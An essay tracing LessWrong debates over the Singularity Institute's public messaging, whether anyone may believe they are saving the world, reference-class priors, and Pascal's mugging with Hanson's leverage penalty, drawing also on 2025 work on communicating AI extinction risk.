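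A supporter who had watched Yudkowsky's filmed debates thought that hedging would also fail. He used to brace for evasions when awkward questions came up, but had learned to relax because Yudkowsky answered directly and sounded reasonable. If Yudkowsky had offered a more acceptable argument that he did not believe, the supporter would have stopped listening. That is a good reason not to fake doubt, but multifoliaterose mainly wanted the staff to keep controversial claims to themselves until they could support them, which doesn't require pretending to believe anything else.

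Other replies questioned whether the lost listeners mattered. Someone on the institute's side wrote that he would rather have a few really good allies than many mediocre ones who thought the idea was cool and did nothing. He cared about the top 5 per cent of listeners, not the average. Multifoliaterose understood Vassar to mean that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be useful. He admitted that he might have misunderstood Vassar, but rejected the argument. In his experience, very intelligent people were often not very open to strange ideas, and they could still do good research.

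A small organisation can sensibly prefer a few committed researchers to thousands of mild sympathisers. But using bold claims to select them tends to drive away people who distrust unsupported claims, and those people are the most likely to notice the institute's mistakes. The institute also needed more than researchers. When a newcomer asked why laypeople's opinions mattered if specialists had to solve the problem, another user listed government funding agencies, technology companies, military decision-makers and students choosing a career.

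One commenter thought better publicity would not be enough. People who study epidemics have to pass peer review and persuade governments to fund them, so they learn to justify what they say. The institute had never faced such demands, and the commenter thought its public relations were poor because it had too little support for its claims.

### The critic's own public relations

Multifoliaterose followed this post with three more, and they went badly. He listed eight of his mistakes in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* on 1 October 2010. He had started posting during the Singularity Summit, when the staff were too busy to reply, and some readers took this for an ambush. He had criticised without praising, had written while upset, and had attacked Yudkowsky personally without first trying gentler methods. Before giving his reasons, he had also said that Yudkowsky's project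 was very unlikely to succeed.

He thought he should have shown his drafts to a supporter of the institute. When he later talked to Shulman at length, he found that he had misread some of the institute's policies and had not known about activities he considered valuable. In one of the posts he had recommended two charities working in poor countries over the institute. Readers took this to mean that he opposed all work on existential risk, although he was looking for a better way to fund it.

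His own experience fits his theory fairly well. Some readers decided that he was hostile and stopped taking his arguments seriously, much as he had said listeners did with Yudkowsky. It also led him to a better reply to Nesov. A speaker can seem less confident, without saying anything false, by giving the reasons before the conclusion. This works well in an essay but is harder in a short video answer, especially for someone whose reasons fill hundreds of posts.

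Multifoliaterose also explained that his pessimism applied only to Yudkowsky's attempt to build a Friendly AI with a dozen or fewer people. He now said that Yudkowsky's networking and advocacy might be "positive and highly significant". This was a large concession, since in August he had argued that the institute's way of talking in public did more harm than its work did good. In February 2014 he added a note to the original post saying that he had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute. He still thought his concerns were legitimate, but less important than he had believed, and he said that they no longer applied to MIRI.

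### The "arrogance problem" of 2012

In January 2012 Muehlhauser raised the subject himself in *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* and asked readers what the institute should do. One reader complained that its staff claimed extraordinary powers of rationality but could not get one in 200 volunteers to share some links. Muehlhauser conceded that there were many things the institute was not yet good at, and said it had recently improved its work with volunteers by taking advice from another organisation. Muehlhauser had also asked around about the complaint that Yudkowsky claimed world-class mathematical ability, and found nobody who remembered such a claim. The institute had in fact considered hiring Yudkowsky an advanced mathematics tutor.

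Muehlhauser also defended Yudkowsky's record. He cited an early work on Friendly AI, which he considered far ahead of its time, as well as the Sequences and what he called the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction ever written. He added that a two-hour conversation with Shulman would probably resolve many people's doubts about the institute's ability. A reader said an outsider would see this list as an eleven-year-old work that its author now considered defunct, some esoteric blog posts, a rewritten children's story and a colleague who was pretty smart.

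Yudkowsky later told Scientific American that he could use diagrams to explain Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, but needed fiction to make people feel what using it was like. One LessWrong user said the story had helped him interest people his own age in existential risk. Another pointed out that this worked only with people who had read it, while a list of journal articles impresses even people who haven't read them.

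Most of the advice was about achievements more than tone. Readers wanted new mathematical results, a couple of technical papers a year, or the solution to a well-known problem in another field. They suggested that the institute pay a graduate student to format its papers if that took too long. One reader recalled a statement that the institute had enough ideas on decision theory for 30 to 40 publishable papers, and asked why it had published none of them. A former physics student said that scientists treat a lack of modesty as the mark of a crank, and gave the example of Stephen Hawking, who did not call his own discovery "Hawking radiation".

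Another user suggested that Yudkowsky should make all the arrogant-sounding statements, since everyone expected them from him. The rest of the staff would stay humble and even write such statements for him. Someone else objected that supporters would feel manipulated when they found out. This objection is serious because the organisation asked people to trust its reasoning.

Most of these readers wanted the institute to close the gap between its claims and its evidence by showing more evidence rather than by claiming less. But the meteorite remark implied that nobody else could take over from its author, and even an excellent paper would not show that.

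### Bold about the danger or bold about oneself

Nate Soares, who had just written the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argued in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people who worried about AI were too timid. He wrote that listeners treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He described a dinner at which the other guests told an elected official that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that he was worried about machines wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

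Soares's main evidence was the early praise for the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Nearly everyone they reached through distant personal connections also took the subject seriously. But few of the celebrities they wrote to without an introduction replied, and most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. These results show that a blunt message doesn't repel every serious reader, but not that bluntness works better than caution, because nobody gave a milder book to a similar group.

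Soares acknowledged a similar difficulty with SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to talk much more explicitly about extinction. After the governor vetoed it, one drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a young industry. He accepted that the veto fitted both explanations. A critic on LessWrong attributed the friendlier reception in Washington almost entirely to the progress of AI, which implies that the same words would have failed a few years earlier.

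Soares agreed with part of what multifoliaterose had said in 2010. In a footnote, he said he wanted courage in the content of what people said, and he granted that apparent arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. He was defending bold claims about the cause, while the meteorite remark was offensive as a claim about a person. He also had an advantage over Yudkowsky, because a speaker in 2025 could ask a sceptic what they knew that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers did not, instead of asking them to trust a little-known institute.

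### Extinction messages and the general public

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested whether warnings of extinction make ordinary people want to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so each message came up about three times per person.

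Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and ranked only fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. These explanations come from earlier psychological research, and the survey did not test them.

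The method forces people to choose between messages, so one theme had to come last even if all six moved people. The ranking doesn't show that a warning of extinction makes anyone less willing to act than silence would. With only three messages per theme, a single bad one can also shift the theme's average a lot, and one line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. The survey did not vary the speaker, so it provides little evidence about multifoliaterose's main worry, that listeners turn against a true warning because they dislike the person who gives it.

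There is evidence against relying on extinction warnings to win broad public support. Trippenbach and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in March 2026, described a public that had moved on from the subject and was using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

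The survey is less of a problem for the institute's old preference for a few strong allies. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that people already working on AI safety joined because of early warnings of mortal danger, and that they seem unusual in responding this way. The message that is least effective with the public can therefore still be the best for recruiting researchers.

For everyone else, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children, hoping that public pressure will lead to laws that also reduce the larger risks. Soares thinks this is useless at best, because it draws attention away from extinction and listeners can sense when a speaker is holding something back. The survey can't settle this disagreement, since it measured which messages people preferred, not which laws would follow. A campaign about children might produce strict rules for chatbots but leave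 companies just as free to build a superhuman machine.

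## May anyone believe they are saving the world?

Multifoliaterose first objected to the meteorite remark because of its effect on listeners. On 19 August 2010, two days after asking the institute to compare AI with other dangers, he challenged the belief behind the remark in *The Importance of Self-Doubt*. He argued that nobody can have good reason to think himself the most important person in history before he has visibly changed its course. He wanted to settle this before judging whether donating to the institute was the most cost-effective way to reduce existential risk.

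### Pride in doubting oneself

Multifoliaterose thought that people fit new information into whatever story makes them feel best about themselves, because natural selection favored ancestors who gained status. As an example, he said that in high school he had believed God had planned for him to save the human race. He had also made the opposite mistake for years, giving too much weight to other people's careless opinions because he assumed they had thought as carefully as he had.

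His remedy was to treat self-doubt as morally important. People are tempted to dismiss evidence that they matter less than they thought, because it is painful. If they also take pride in doubting themselves, dismissing the evidence is painful too, so they are more likely to accept it.

Yudkowsky had given nearly the opposite advice in "Tsuyoku Naritai!", an essay whose title is Japanese for "I want to become stronger". He told readers not to take pride in confessing their biases, because people who are proud of a flaw become reluctant to lose it. They should admit a flaw only if they could say what they planned to do about it. In another essay he observed that people commonly condemn overconfidence but not the misuse of humility. Someone who keeps correcting for pride may therefore become too humble without noticing.

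Both men assumed that people defend whatever they are proud of. If so, multifoliaterose's remedy has a weakness, because a person can be proud of doubting himself and never change his mind. Yudkowsky's remedy has a weakness too, because a person who wants only to grow stronger has little reason to look for evidence that he is working on the wrong problem. Neither man offered evidence about which habit produces better judgment.

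### The charge and its corrections

JRMayne, a user commenting on the earlier post about public relations, had written that Yudkowsky seemed to be calling himself the most important person in human history. JRMayne thought this so badly mistaken that it greatly lowered his estimate of what the institute would achieve. Unlike multifoliaterose, he did not want Yudkowsky to stop saying such things, because Yudkowsky would still think them and donors were better off knowing what he thought.

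Yudkowsky replied to JRMayne without disputing this reading of his views. Multifoliaterose then invited Yudkowsky to deny that he held the belief, and took his silence as a sign that he did. Multifoliaterose argued that the modern world is too complicated for anyone to hold it with good reason "without actually doing something which very visibly and decisively alters the fate of humanity". He wrote that anyone who held it at present was suffering from "extreme delusions of grandeur", but that he did not know whether this was true of Yudkowsky or whether the institute merely had a public relations problem.

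Multifoliaterose soon qualified the charge, after the user Airedale, a donor and former visiting fellow at the institute, pointed him to "The Level Above Mine", an essay in which Yudkowsky had expressed doubt about his own abilities. He added a note to his post saying that he found this reassuring and was now much less confident that Yudkowsky held the belief, though he still wanted a clear denial. In February 2014 he added another note, as he did with his earlier post, saying that the post carried unnecessary negative connotations and that its criticisms did not apply to MIRI at that time.

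Yudkowsky's silence was weak evidence, because he might have said nothing whether he thought himself the most important person in history or found the question embarrassing. The staff had been busy with the Singularity Summit and an academic workshop, and Yudkowsky later gave another reason, that arguing about one's own importance is "a sure loss once the argument starts".

Yudkowsky had also criticised his own past. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled persuading a would-be AI designer that safety mattered, after which the man lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky called this reaction a trap, one he had known better than to fall into when he looked back in late 2002 at his own AI proposals from 1997. Such a confession flatters the person who makes it, because only someone very important could have come so close to ending the world. Yudkowsky's rejection of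 his old proposals shows that he could change his mind about AI, but it is much weaker evidence of how much he doubted his work in 2010, since he could have been equally sure that his old views were foolish and his current ones were right.

### Yudkowsky's reductio

Yudkowsky asked whether the post implied that nobody may ever believe they are saving the world. He then tried to show that such a rule leads to an absurd result.

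If a problem is critical to Friendly AI and almost nobody is working on it, a person who works on it and knows both facts can infer that his work is extremely important. If nobody may draw that conclusion, then nobody can know both facts. One could then tell, without studying AI, that a problem is not known to be critical, simply because it would be conceited to believe otherwise. Yudkowsky's example was reflective decision theory, which would describe how a machine should reason about changing itself. He thought it was key to Friendly AI and that practically nobody was working on it. He agreed that this was ridiculous, but told his critics to "blame the world, not me". His policy was to think about the technical problem and not worry about how important it made him.

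He was right that modesty is no guide to decision theory. But to get from "this problem is critical and neglected" to "I am extremely important", he has to rely on an unstated premise, that this particular person can make progress on the problem and that nobody else would have done so. Someone can reject that premise, and with it the conclusion, without disputing any facts about AI. Multifoliaterose's rule can therefore be read as a claim that people can know little about their own effect on history, which implies nothing about which problems matter.

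A user called khafra raised a different objection, that Yudkowsky had treated the rule as absolute. Khafra wrote that it could also describe a reference class of people who believe they are among the most important in the world and have not yet done anything visible to change it. Belonging to that class makes the belief less likely to be true but does not rule it out. Multifoliaterose confirmed that he had meant this.

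As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people have belonged to this class and one of them was right. Anyone who knows only that Yudkowsky belongs to it should give him a one in 10,000 chance of being right. If his arguments about AI are a hundred times more likely to come from someone who is right than from someone who is wrong, his chance rises to about 1 per cent. If they are 10,000 times more likely, it rises to about 50 per cent. Someone can therefore start from a low figure and still conclude that he is right, but only with very strong evidence, which could take forms other than a visible change in the course of history. Khafra thought it an open question whether the danger from AI and the lack of serious effort against it were strong enough evidence.

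The choice of reference class is a weakness here, because someone could equally place Yudkowsky among people who start working on a real danger before others notice it, and that group has a better record. One commenter complained that arguing from reference classes when you have more specific knowledge is a way of filtering the evidence. This complaint has most force for people who can judge the specific arguments themselves. Yudkowsky could study decision theory directly and had little to learn about it from the record of false prophets. But a donor who could not follow the mathematics was relying on Yudkowsky's word, and needed to know how often similar people had been right. One defender said that if multifoliaterose had only been describing a reference class, there was little left to do but suggest that he read Yudkowsky's posts on Friendly AI, but most donors were never going to read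 them.

Yudkowsky made one concession when asked whether he would admit to being ambitious, answering, "Success is not assured." He also tried to deny that he was the protagonist, because "the world is not a story", but an extra negative reversed his meaning, as a reader pointed out.

### Nine statements, one of them about a person

The commenter who replied most carefully to *The Importance of Self-Doubt* thought that multifoliaterose had conflated several issues, and listed nine statements about an unnamed person, X.

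1. The world is in danger, and saving it would matter more than most other things people can do.
2. Friendly AI is possible.
3. Friendly AI, if possible, would help to save the world.
4. X's work contributes to developing Friendly AI.
5. X's work contributes to saving the world.
6. Most people's work does not.
7. X's activity is more important than that of most other people.
8. X believes that it is.
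9. X suffers from delusions of grandeur.

If Friendly AI is possible and would help save the world, and X's work contributes to it, then X's work contributes to saving the world. If saving the world matters more than most things, and most people's work does nothing towards it, then X's work is more important than most people's. X is then right to believe this, and the belief is not a sign of delusion. The only independent claim about X in this argument is that X's work contributes to Friendly AI. A critic who thinks X is deluded must therefore show that X's work contributes nothing to it, or dispute one of the claims about the world, which have nothing to do with X's character.

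The commenter added that the contribution need not be large. If X lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, with seven billion people alive, it would save 7,000 lives in expectation, more than almost any doctor saves. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was overconfident about his technical contribution, but that even a small contribution would make his work very important.

Multifoliaterose agreed with almost all of this. He accepted that people working on Friendly AI could credibly believe their work had a higher expected value than that of 99.99 per cent of the population, and perhaps more. He denied only that Yudkowsky could credibly claim the highest expected value of anyone who had ever lived. In a world of seven billion, 700,000 people rank above 99.99 per cent of the population. The nine statements support a place in that group, but no number of claims about the danger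 of AI can show that one member ranks above the rest.

Other readers disputed individual statements. One wrote that farmers and chip designers keep a technological society running, and that only such a society can protect itself from natural disasters. The commenter answered that removing any one farmer would hardly change the future. The reader asked whether the same was true of X, since many clever people had worked on AI without any one of them making much difference. Someone else pointed out that people may contribute to Friendly AI without meaning to, for example by solving a philosophical puzzle that its designers later need or by finding ways to enhance human intelligence. Each of these points reduces the difference in importance between X and everyone else without eliminating it.

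JRMayne thought the list left out what he objected to. In his view, X also believed that nobody else could do the work, that only this project was likely to save the world, and that Friendly AI would solve the world's biological and political problems as well. He did not object to someone who says, "I may turn out to be the critical person on this project", or even to someone who claims to have the best mind in the field, provided he admits that others are involved and that the danger may never arise. He did object to a person who believes that only he can succeed and that all his critics are ignorant, stupid or irrational. This test is useful to an outsider because it depends on how a person treats disagreement, which anyone can observe, and not on how much is at stake.

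A user called cousin_it asked what would change if Yudkowsky turned into a crank, since AI already had so many. Another user replied that if Yudkowsky really could influence the future, a lack of self-doubt might waste that ability. In *The Lord of the Rings*, the user argued, a Frodo who thinks he can beat the Nazgûl in hand-to-hand combat would be worse than no Frodo. An arrogant Frodo may also drive away his companions. Yudkowsky saw some humour in the idea that being deluded about his own importance was terrible because he might destroy the world. He had a point, but even an unimportant man can do harm if he attracts money and talent that would have gone to better projects.

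### Would someone else have done it?

Yudkowsky's work could be critical even if he was replaceable. One commenter asked him to suppose that he died in a car accident the next day. Even if he was right about nearly everything, someone else might still eventually think about reflective decision theory. The commenter, who credited the point to Carl Shulman, argued that if the problem has to be solved, people will probably take it up once it becomes urgent.

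If that is right, a pioneer mainly gets the results sooner. Suppose, again with invented figures, that others would reach the same results ten years later, and that there is a 5 per cent chance of a superhuman machine arriving in that time. The pioneer's work then has a 5 per cent chance of making a difference. That is still a great deal if the machine would kill everyone, but it is far less than the meteorite remark implied. The argument is weaker if AI goes from an academic curiosity to a danger within months, because theorists who start when the problem becomes urgent may not have enough time.

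Yudkowsky's defenders thought he was rare mainly in his willingness to do the work. Airedale read his answer about the meteorite as saying that few people could continue his research, and fewer still wanted to make it their life's work. Another reader said that if Yudkowsky's death doomed the world, it would be because no one else had tried, not because no one else could have succeeded. This makes the claim about him less boastful, and it means the claim could stop being true. A commenter said that would happen if a billionaire put most of their fortune into Friendly AI, a dozen brilliant academics took up the problem, or some other approach proved many times more cost-effective.

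Several people can also be indispensable at once. One reader imagined several projects, all necessary for survival and each with a person who understood it better than anyone else. Each of those people could truthfully say what Yudkowsky had said about himself, though at most one of them could be the most important.

A user called Unknowns accepted that some people may reasonably believe they are saving the world. He mentioned Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. What he thought unreasonable was to reach the belief decades in advance through a long chain of intuitive steps. More exactly, he thought nobody could be highly confident of all three of these beliefs together:

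- I am critical to a Friendly AI project that has a significant chance of success.
- Friendly AI has no significant chance without this project.
- The world is doomed without Friendly AI.

If each of the three claims has a 90 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 73 per cent. Unknowns thought an opinion with that probability could easily be wrong. He himself gave the first and the last at most 20 per cent each, and all three together no more than 5 per cent. Yudkowsky answered that he certainly did not put the combination as high as 70 per cent, and that he had been objecting to the idea of a forbidden conclusion, whatever its probability. By this point the two were much closer than the tone of the discussion suggests, since neither thought the belief was forbidden or nearly certain.

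Another reader suggested that such beliefs become suspect once dozens of other smart people accept the danger, since some of them could presumably do the work. Yudkowsky replied that dozens might not be enough. He had asked Herreshoff whether he had ever met anyone who seemed to have more raw intellectual power than Yudkowsky, and Herreshoff had named the mathematician John Conway. Yudkowsky took this as proof that some people were smarter than he was, which did not surprise him. He thus acknowledged a superior but still ranked himself extremely high, based on one collaborator's impression. Other readers objected that knowledge of the subject matters more than raw intelligence.

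### One chance in a billion

Multifoliaterose objected mainly to the belief that Yudkowsky was critical to a project with a significant chance of success. He gave Yudkowsky less than a one-in-a-billion chance of playing a critical role in the Friendly AI project Yudkowsky was working on, and thought Yudkowsky had greatly underestimated the problem's difficulty. Yudkowsky said he wished the rules of argument allowed him to declare that his critic had just blown himself up, and asked what multifoliaterose thought he knew about Friendly AI that Yudkowsky did not.

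A commenter showed how hard it is to justify such a small number. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that general AI is easy enough for the world to build within a few decades. Suppose also that, if it is, there is a 1 per cent chance that an extraordinarily able team could build a friendly AI first, and a 10 per cent chance that Yudkowsky assembles such a team. Multiplying the three probabilities gives one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴).

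Multifoliaterose did not have to accept this model. But if he gave it even a 10 per cent chance of being right, and kept his own figure for the other 90 per cent, his overall estimate would be

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 100,000. Almost all of this comes from the model he thinks is probably wrong. To stay near one in a billion, he would need to give that model a weight of no more than about one in 100,000, and few people are entitled to that much confidence about the future of a technology.

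He replied that similar reasoning could justify nearly anything, and promised to explain later. His worry is reasonable. An astrologer could also propose a model and ask for a 10 per cent weight, and the calculation doesn't show which models deserve one. This model does deserve some weight, because it describes an ordinary way for research to succeed and each of its steps is possible. But its three inputs were guesses, so the calculation refutes the figure of one in a billion but doesn't establish one in 100,000.

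In another exchange, a user broke the estimate into different parts. He thought nobody could reasonably put the chance of general AI arriving in the not-too-distant future below 1 per cent. If ten people chosen at random from everyone equally qualified then played critical roles, there would have to be 100 million candidates for Yudkowsky's overall chance of playing one to be as low as one in a billion. The user counted 3.3 million people in all computing and mathematical occupations, of whom perhaps one in a hundred had heard of Friendly AI.

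Multifoliaterose answered that the roles would not go to people at random. In pure mathematics, his own subject, some researchers are many orders of magnitude more productive than others, and he suspected that the institute's researchers were not near the top. He also pointed out that the calculation assumed a friendly machine would come before an unfriendly one. The user's figures leave about 33,000 candidates, each with a chance of roughly three in a million. The two objections would together have to make Yudkowsky's chance 3,000 times smaller to bring it down to one in a billion. That isn't absurd for someone who thinks Friendly AI nearly impossible, but it is a lot to assume about a man already working on the problem full time.

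If playing a critical role meant saving everyone then alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so would be worth seven lives, which a good doctor can match, while a one-in-100,000 chance would be worth 70,000. Multifoliaterose had conceded that people working on Friendly AI could rank themselves above 99.99 per cent of humanity, and a commenter asked how he could believe that and also give Yudkowsky almost no chance of success. Counting future generations, as Bostrom does, would remove most of the conflict between these two beliefs.

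Multifoliaterose also answered that he believed in research communities. One reader compared this to getting a couch down the stairs, which one person has little chance of doing alone but two can probably manage. Similarly, 100,000 researchers of Yudkowsky's ability could do things that one of them has far less than a one-in-100,000 chance of doing alone. Multifoliaterose therefore wanted the institute to work with existing universities instead of attempting Friendly AI by itself. The reply was that open research might give careless builders the tools for a dangerous machine. He accepted that this could justify secrecy, but said that anyone trusted to work in secret should first meet very high standards of judgment and integrity, and he thought the staff had not met them.

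Several readers noticed that he had made an extremely confident estimate right after recommending self-doubt. His advice may still be right, but he had stressed the moral importance of doubt as much as anyone in the discussion, and he was still wrong by several orders of magnitude.

### Accomplishments and self-scepticism

One commenter thought Yudkowsky's psychology was the wrong subject, writing, "It's not self-confidence I'm worried about, it's insularity." The commenter said that the institute had not put its ideas before sceptics who would look down on anyone without a graduate degree, and that anyone who wanted to test his abilities should do so there. The comment ended with "Show us something," a plea for some unmistakable achievement.

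In 2010 the Singularity Institute's defenders had little evidence to offer. They pointed out that LessWrong's pages described the forum as a joint project with the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. Multifoliaterose wrote to Bostrom, who told him that the two institutes had no formal relationship. Defenders also linked to the Singularity Institute's academic papers, but a critic answered that most were technical reports that no journal had accepted. The institute listed about 13 papers at various stages of completion. The best evidence in Yudkowsky's favour was that Bostrom had invited him to write two chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection. An editor would not usually risk his reputation by giving two chapters to a crank. The invitation shows that an expert found Yudkowsky worth reading, but it is far from proof that he could build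 a Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky later said that he did not know how to estimate "heroic probabilities", meaning the chance that someone achieves what looks impossible. He knew of no even-handed rule that would dismiss the hope of saving humanity without also dismissing Google and Apple before they succeeded. He added that such a rule would have implied that he could not do the three to five smaller "impossible" things he had already done. But a rule can be sound even if it would have been wrong about Google. If one in 100,000 new companies changes the world, an investor who doubts every founder who claims they will do so is wrong only once in 100,000 times. The smaller feats are better evidence because they concern Yudkowsky himself, though he conceded that they were much easier.

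The dispute over self-doubt continued in *Self-skepticism*, a later LessWrong post whose full title calls self-skepticism the first principle of rationality. One commenter conceded that the institute's FAQ did not fully answer critics of the Singularity. The FAQ was only meant to give "short answers to common questions", and the longer answers were mostly in peer-reviewed work, such as the chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon and a paper by Shulman and Bostrom. But these works deal with machine intelligence in general, so they address the claim about the cause, not the claim about the person.

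Yudkowsky eventually turned his reply to multifoliaterose into a general principle that one should show a belief is false before discussing the biases of those who hold it, even if the belief is that the Sun orbits the Earth. He followed it himself, arguing at length against modesty before suggesting that status and self-doubt were part of its appeal. A LessWrong commenter objected that hardly anyone recommends modesty in general, and that people recommend it to particular people on particular questions where they have reason to expect error. Multifoliaterose's post fits that description. He had spent years deferring too much to other people's opinions, and he asked for more doubt only on a question where almost everyone would like to believe the flattering answer.

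## How unlikely is it that any person or time matters so much?

Khafra had suggested that people who believe they are saving the world form a reference class with a poor record, but he did not say how low a prior that record justifies. Other writers tried to derive a prior from the size of the claim, asking whether the probability that one person can affect N others should fall as N rises, and how fast. The answer matters because the institute's supporters multiplied probabilities by stakes. If the probability doesn't fall as the stakes grow, even a ridiculous claim will have a higher expected value than a plausible one once its stakes are large enough.

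### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky described such a claim in October 2007, in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger says that unless you give him five dollars, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but someone who maximises expected value has to multiply the tiny chance that he isn't by the number of lives, and the result seems large enough to justify paying.

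The usual ways of assigning priors do not make that chance small enough. They follow Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and halve the prior of a hypothesis for each extra binary digit in the shortest program that describes it. Twenty extra digits make it about a million times less probable. But a short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so a storyteller can vastly increase the number of victims while barely lengthening the story.

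Pascal's Mugging takes its name from Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes belief in God a good bet. A common objection to the wager is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists, and that their infinite rewards cancel out. Several of Yudkowsky's readers argued similarly that the mugger might be just as likely to kill everyone if he gets the money as if he doesn't. Others replied that people do what they say slightly more often than they do the opposite. With finite stakes this large, even the slightest difference in probability determines whether paying is the better bet.

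Some readers proposed a cap on how good or bad any outcome can be. A cap blocks Pascal's mugging, but it can also block Bostrom's argument for making it the top priority to prevent extinction. If nothing can be worth more than ten billion happy lives, a future with trillions of happy people is worth no more than one with ten billion.

Yudkowsky had no solution. He would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the money, but he worried that an AI built to maximise expected value would pay, because it would not dismiss the threat as people do.

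In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers a magical reward the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so he hands it over.

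Earlier in the conversation, Pascal thought there was perhaps one chance in a thousand that the mugger would bring back ten times the contents of the wallet, but a much lower chance that he would bring back 2,000 times as much, because he doubted that the man had the money. When the mugger claimed magic powers, Pascal named a probability before he heard the size of the reward, and never revised it. He would have kept his wallet if his probability had fallen as fast as the promise grew. But he needed a new reason to lower it, since magic powers have no obvious limit.

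### Hanson's leverage penalty

Hanson offered a reason in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, suggesting that one should expect little correlation between situations where very many people get hurt and what any random person claims to be able to cause. Yudkowsky later called this a leverage penalty. Power over many others is necessarily rare, because the people in a crowd of a million can't each decide what happens to all the rest.

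The penalty follows from a simple count. Suppose a world contains M people, and at most k people can be decisive for any one person's fate. Now count the pairs that consist of a decisive person and someone whose fate that person decides. There are at most k × M pairs. Anyone who is decisive for N people accounts for N pairs, so at most k × M / N people can have that much power. Dividing by M gives their share of the population:

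share of people who are decisive for N others ≤ k / N.

Someone who knows nothing yet about his own position should put his chance of being decisive for N people at no more than k/N. If k is 1, his chance of being decisive for a billion people is at most one in a billion. Multiplying this chance by the N lives at stake gives an expected value of at most k lives, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

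Evidence raises this expected value in proportion to its strength. Suppose the mugger does something that is a million times more likely if he is honest than if he is lying. The expected value then rises to about a million times k lives, whether he claims that 3↑↑↑3 people are at stake or vastly more. The penalty's great attraction is that it makes the decision depend on the mugger's evidence rather than on the size of his claim.

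However, the rule does not clearly apply to every case. One commenter imagined the mugger threatening an enormous number of factory-farmed pigs instead of people. The count assumes that you could have been any of those affected, and it is unclear whether you could have been a pig. Yudkowsky later suggested replacing the count of people with a count of points in a network of causes.

He also noticed that under this rule, the expected values of all possible offers add up to infinity. If the chance is exactly 1/N, five dollars buys one expected life. But you could instead offer the mugger a penny to save one five-hundredth as many people. That story is five hundred times more probable, so the penny also buys one expected life, and there are endlessly many such offers. Yudkowsky therefore proposed combining the leverage penalty with the older penalty for complexity, so that longer stories count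 for less and the total stays finite.

### How evidence meets a low prior

Someone who starts with a prior of one in a billion can still be convinced by evidence. In the 2010 discussion of self-doubt, where multifoliaterose had given Yudkowsky a chance smaller than that, a LessWrong user imagined a machine that tests a religious doctrine. The machine prints a 1 every time if the doctrine is true, and 0 or 1 at random if it is false. Ten 1s in a row would come up by luck once in 1,024 attempts, and thirty about once in a billion. Thirty 1s therefore have a likelihood ratio of 2³⁰, or about 10⁹, which raises a prior of one in a billion to about 50 per cent.

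Another user complicated the example by imagining a trillion versions of the doctrine that differ by a paragraph in the holy book, of which at most one is true. If you pick one at random and the machine prints thirty 1s, the odds that you picked the true version are 10⁹ to 10¹², or about one in 1,000, so the result is almost certainly a fluke even though it feels like proof. But each new 1 doubles the odds, so a fairly short run can overcome even a very low prior. Ten more 1s would bring the probability to about 50 per cent, and another ten would bring it to 99.9 per cent.

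The doubling depends on the digits being independent. If there is one chance in a million that somebody rigged the machine to print only 1s, the likelihood ratio can never exceed about a million, however long the run, and the probability of the chosen version of the doctrine never rises above about one in a million. A donor who read fifty of Yudkowsky's essays was in a similar position. If one mistaken assumption could make all fifty persuasive and wrong, the fiftieth added much less evidence than the first.

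*Strong evidence is common*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an everyday example of a huge change in belief. Someone who wakes up on a bus would have thought the exact scene outside extremely unlikely beforehand, but they believe in it as soon as they open their eyes. Sight is better evidence than argument here because hardly anything except that scene would produce that view, while many false theories have good arguments for them.

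### Pascal's Muggle

In 2013 Yudkowsky discussed priors so low that no evidence could overcome them. He called someone who holds them a Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. In his story, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). The Muggle puts the probability at one in a googolplex and declines, and still declines after the mugger opens a portal of blue fire in the sky.

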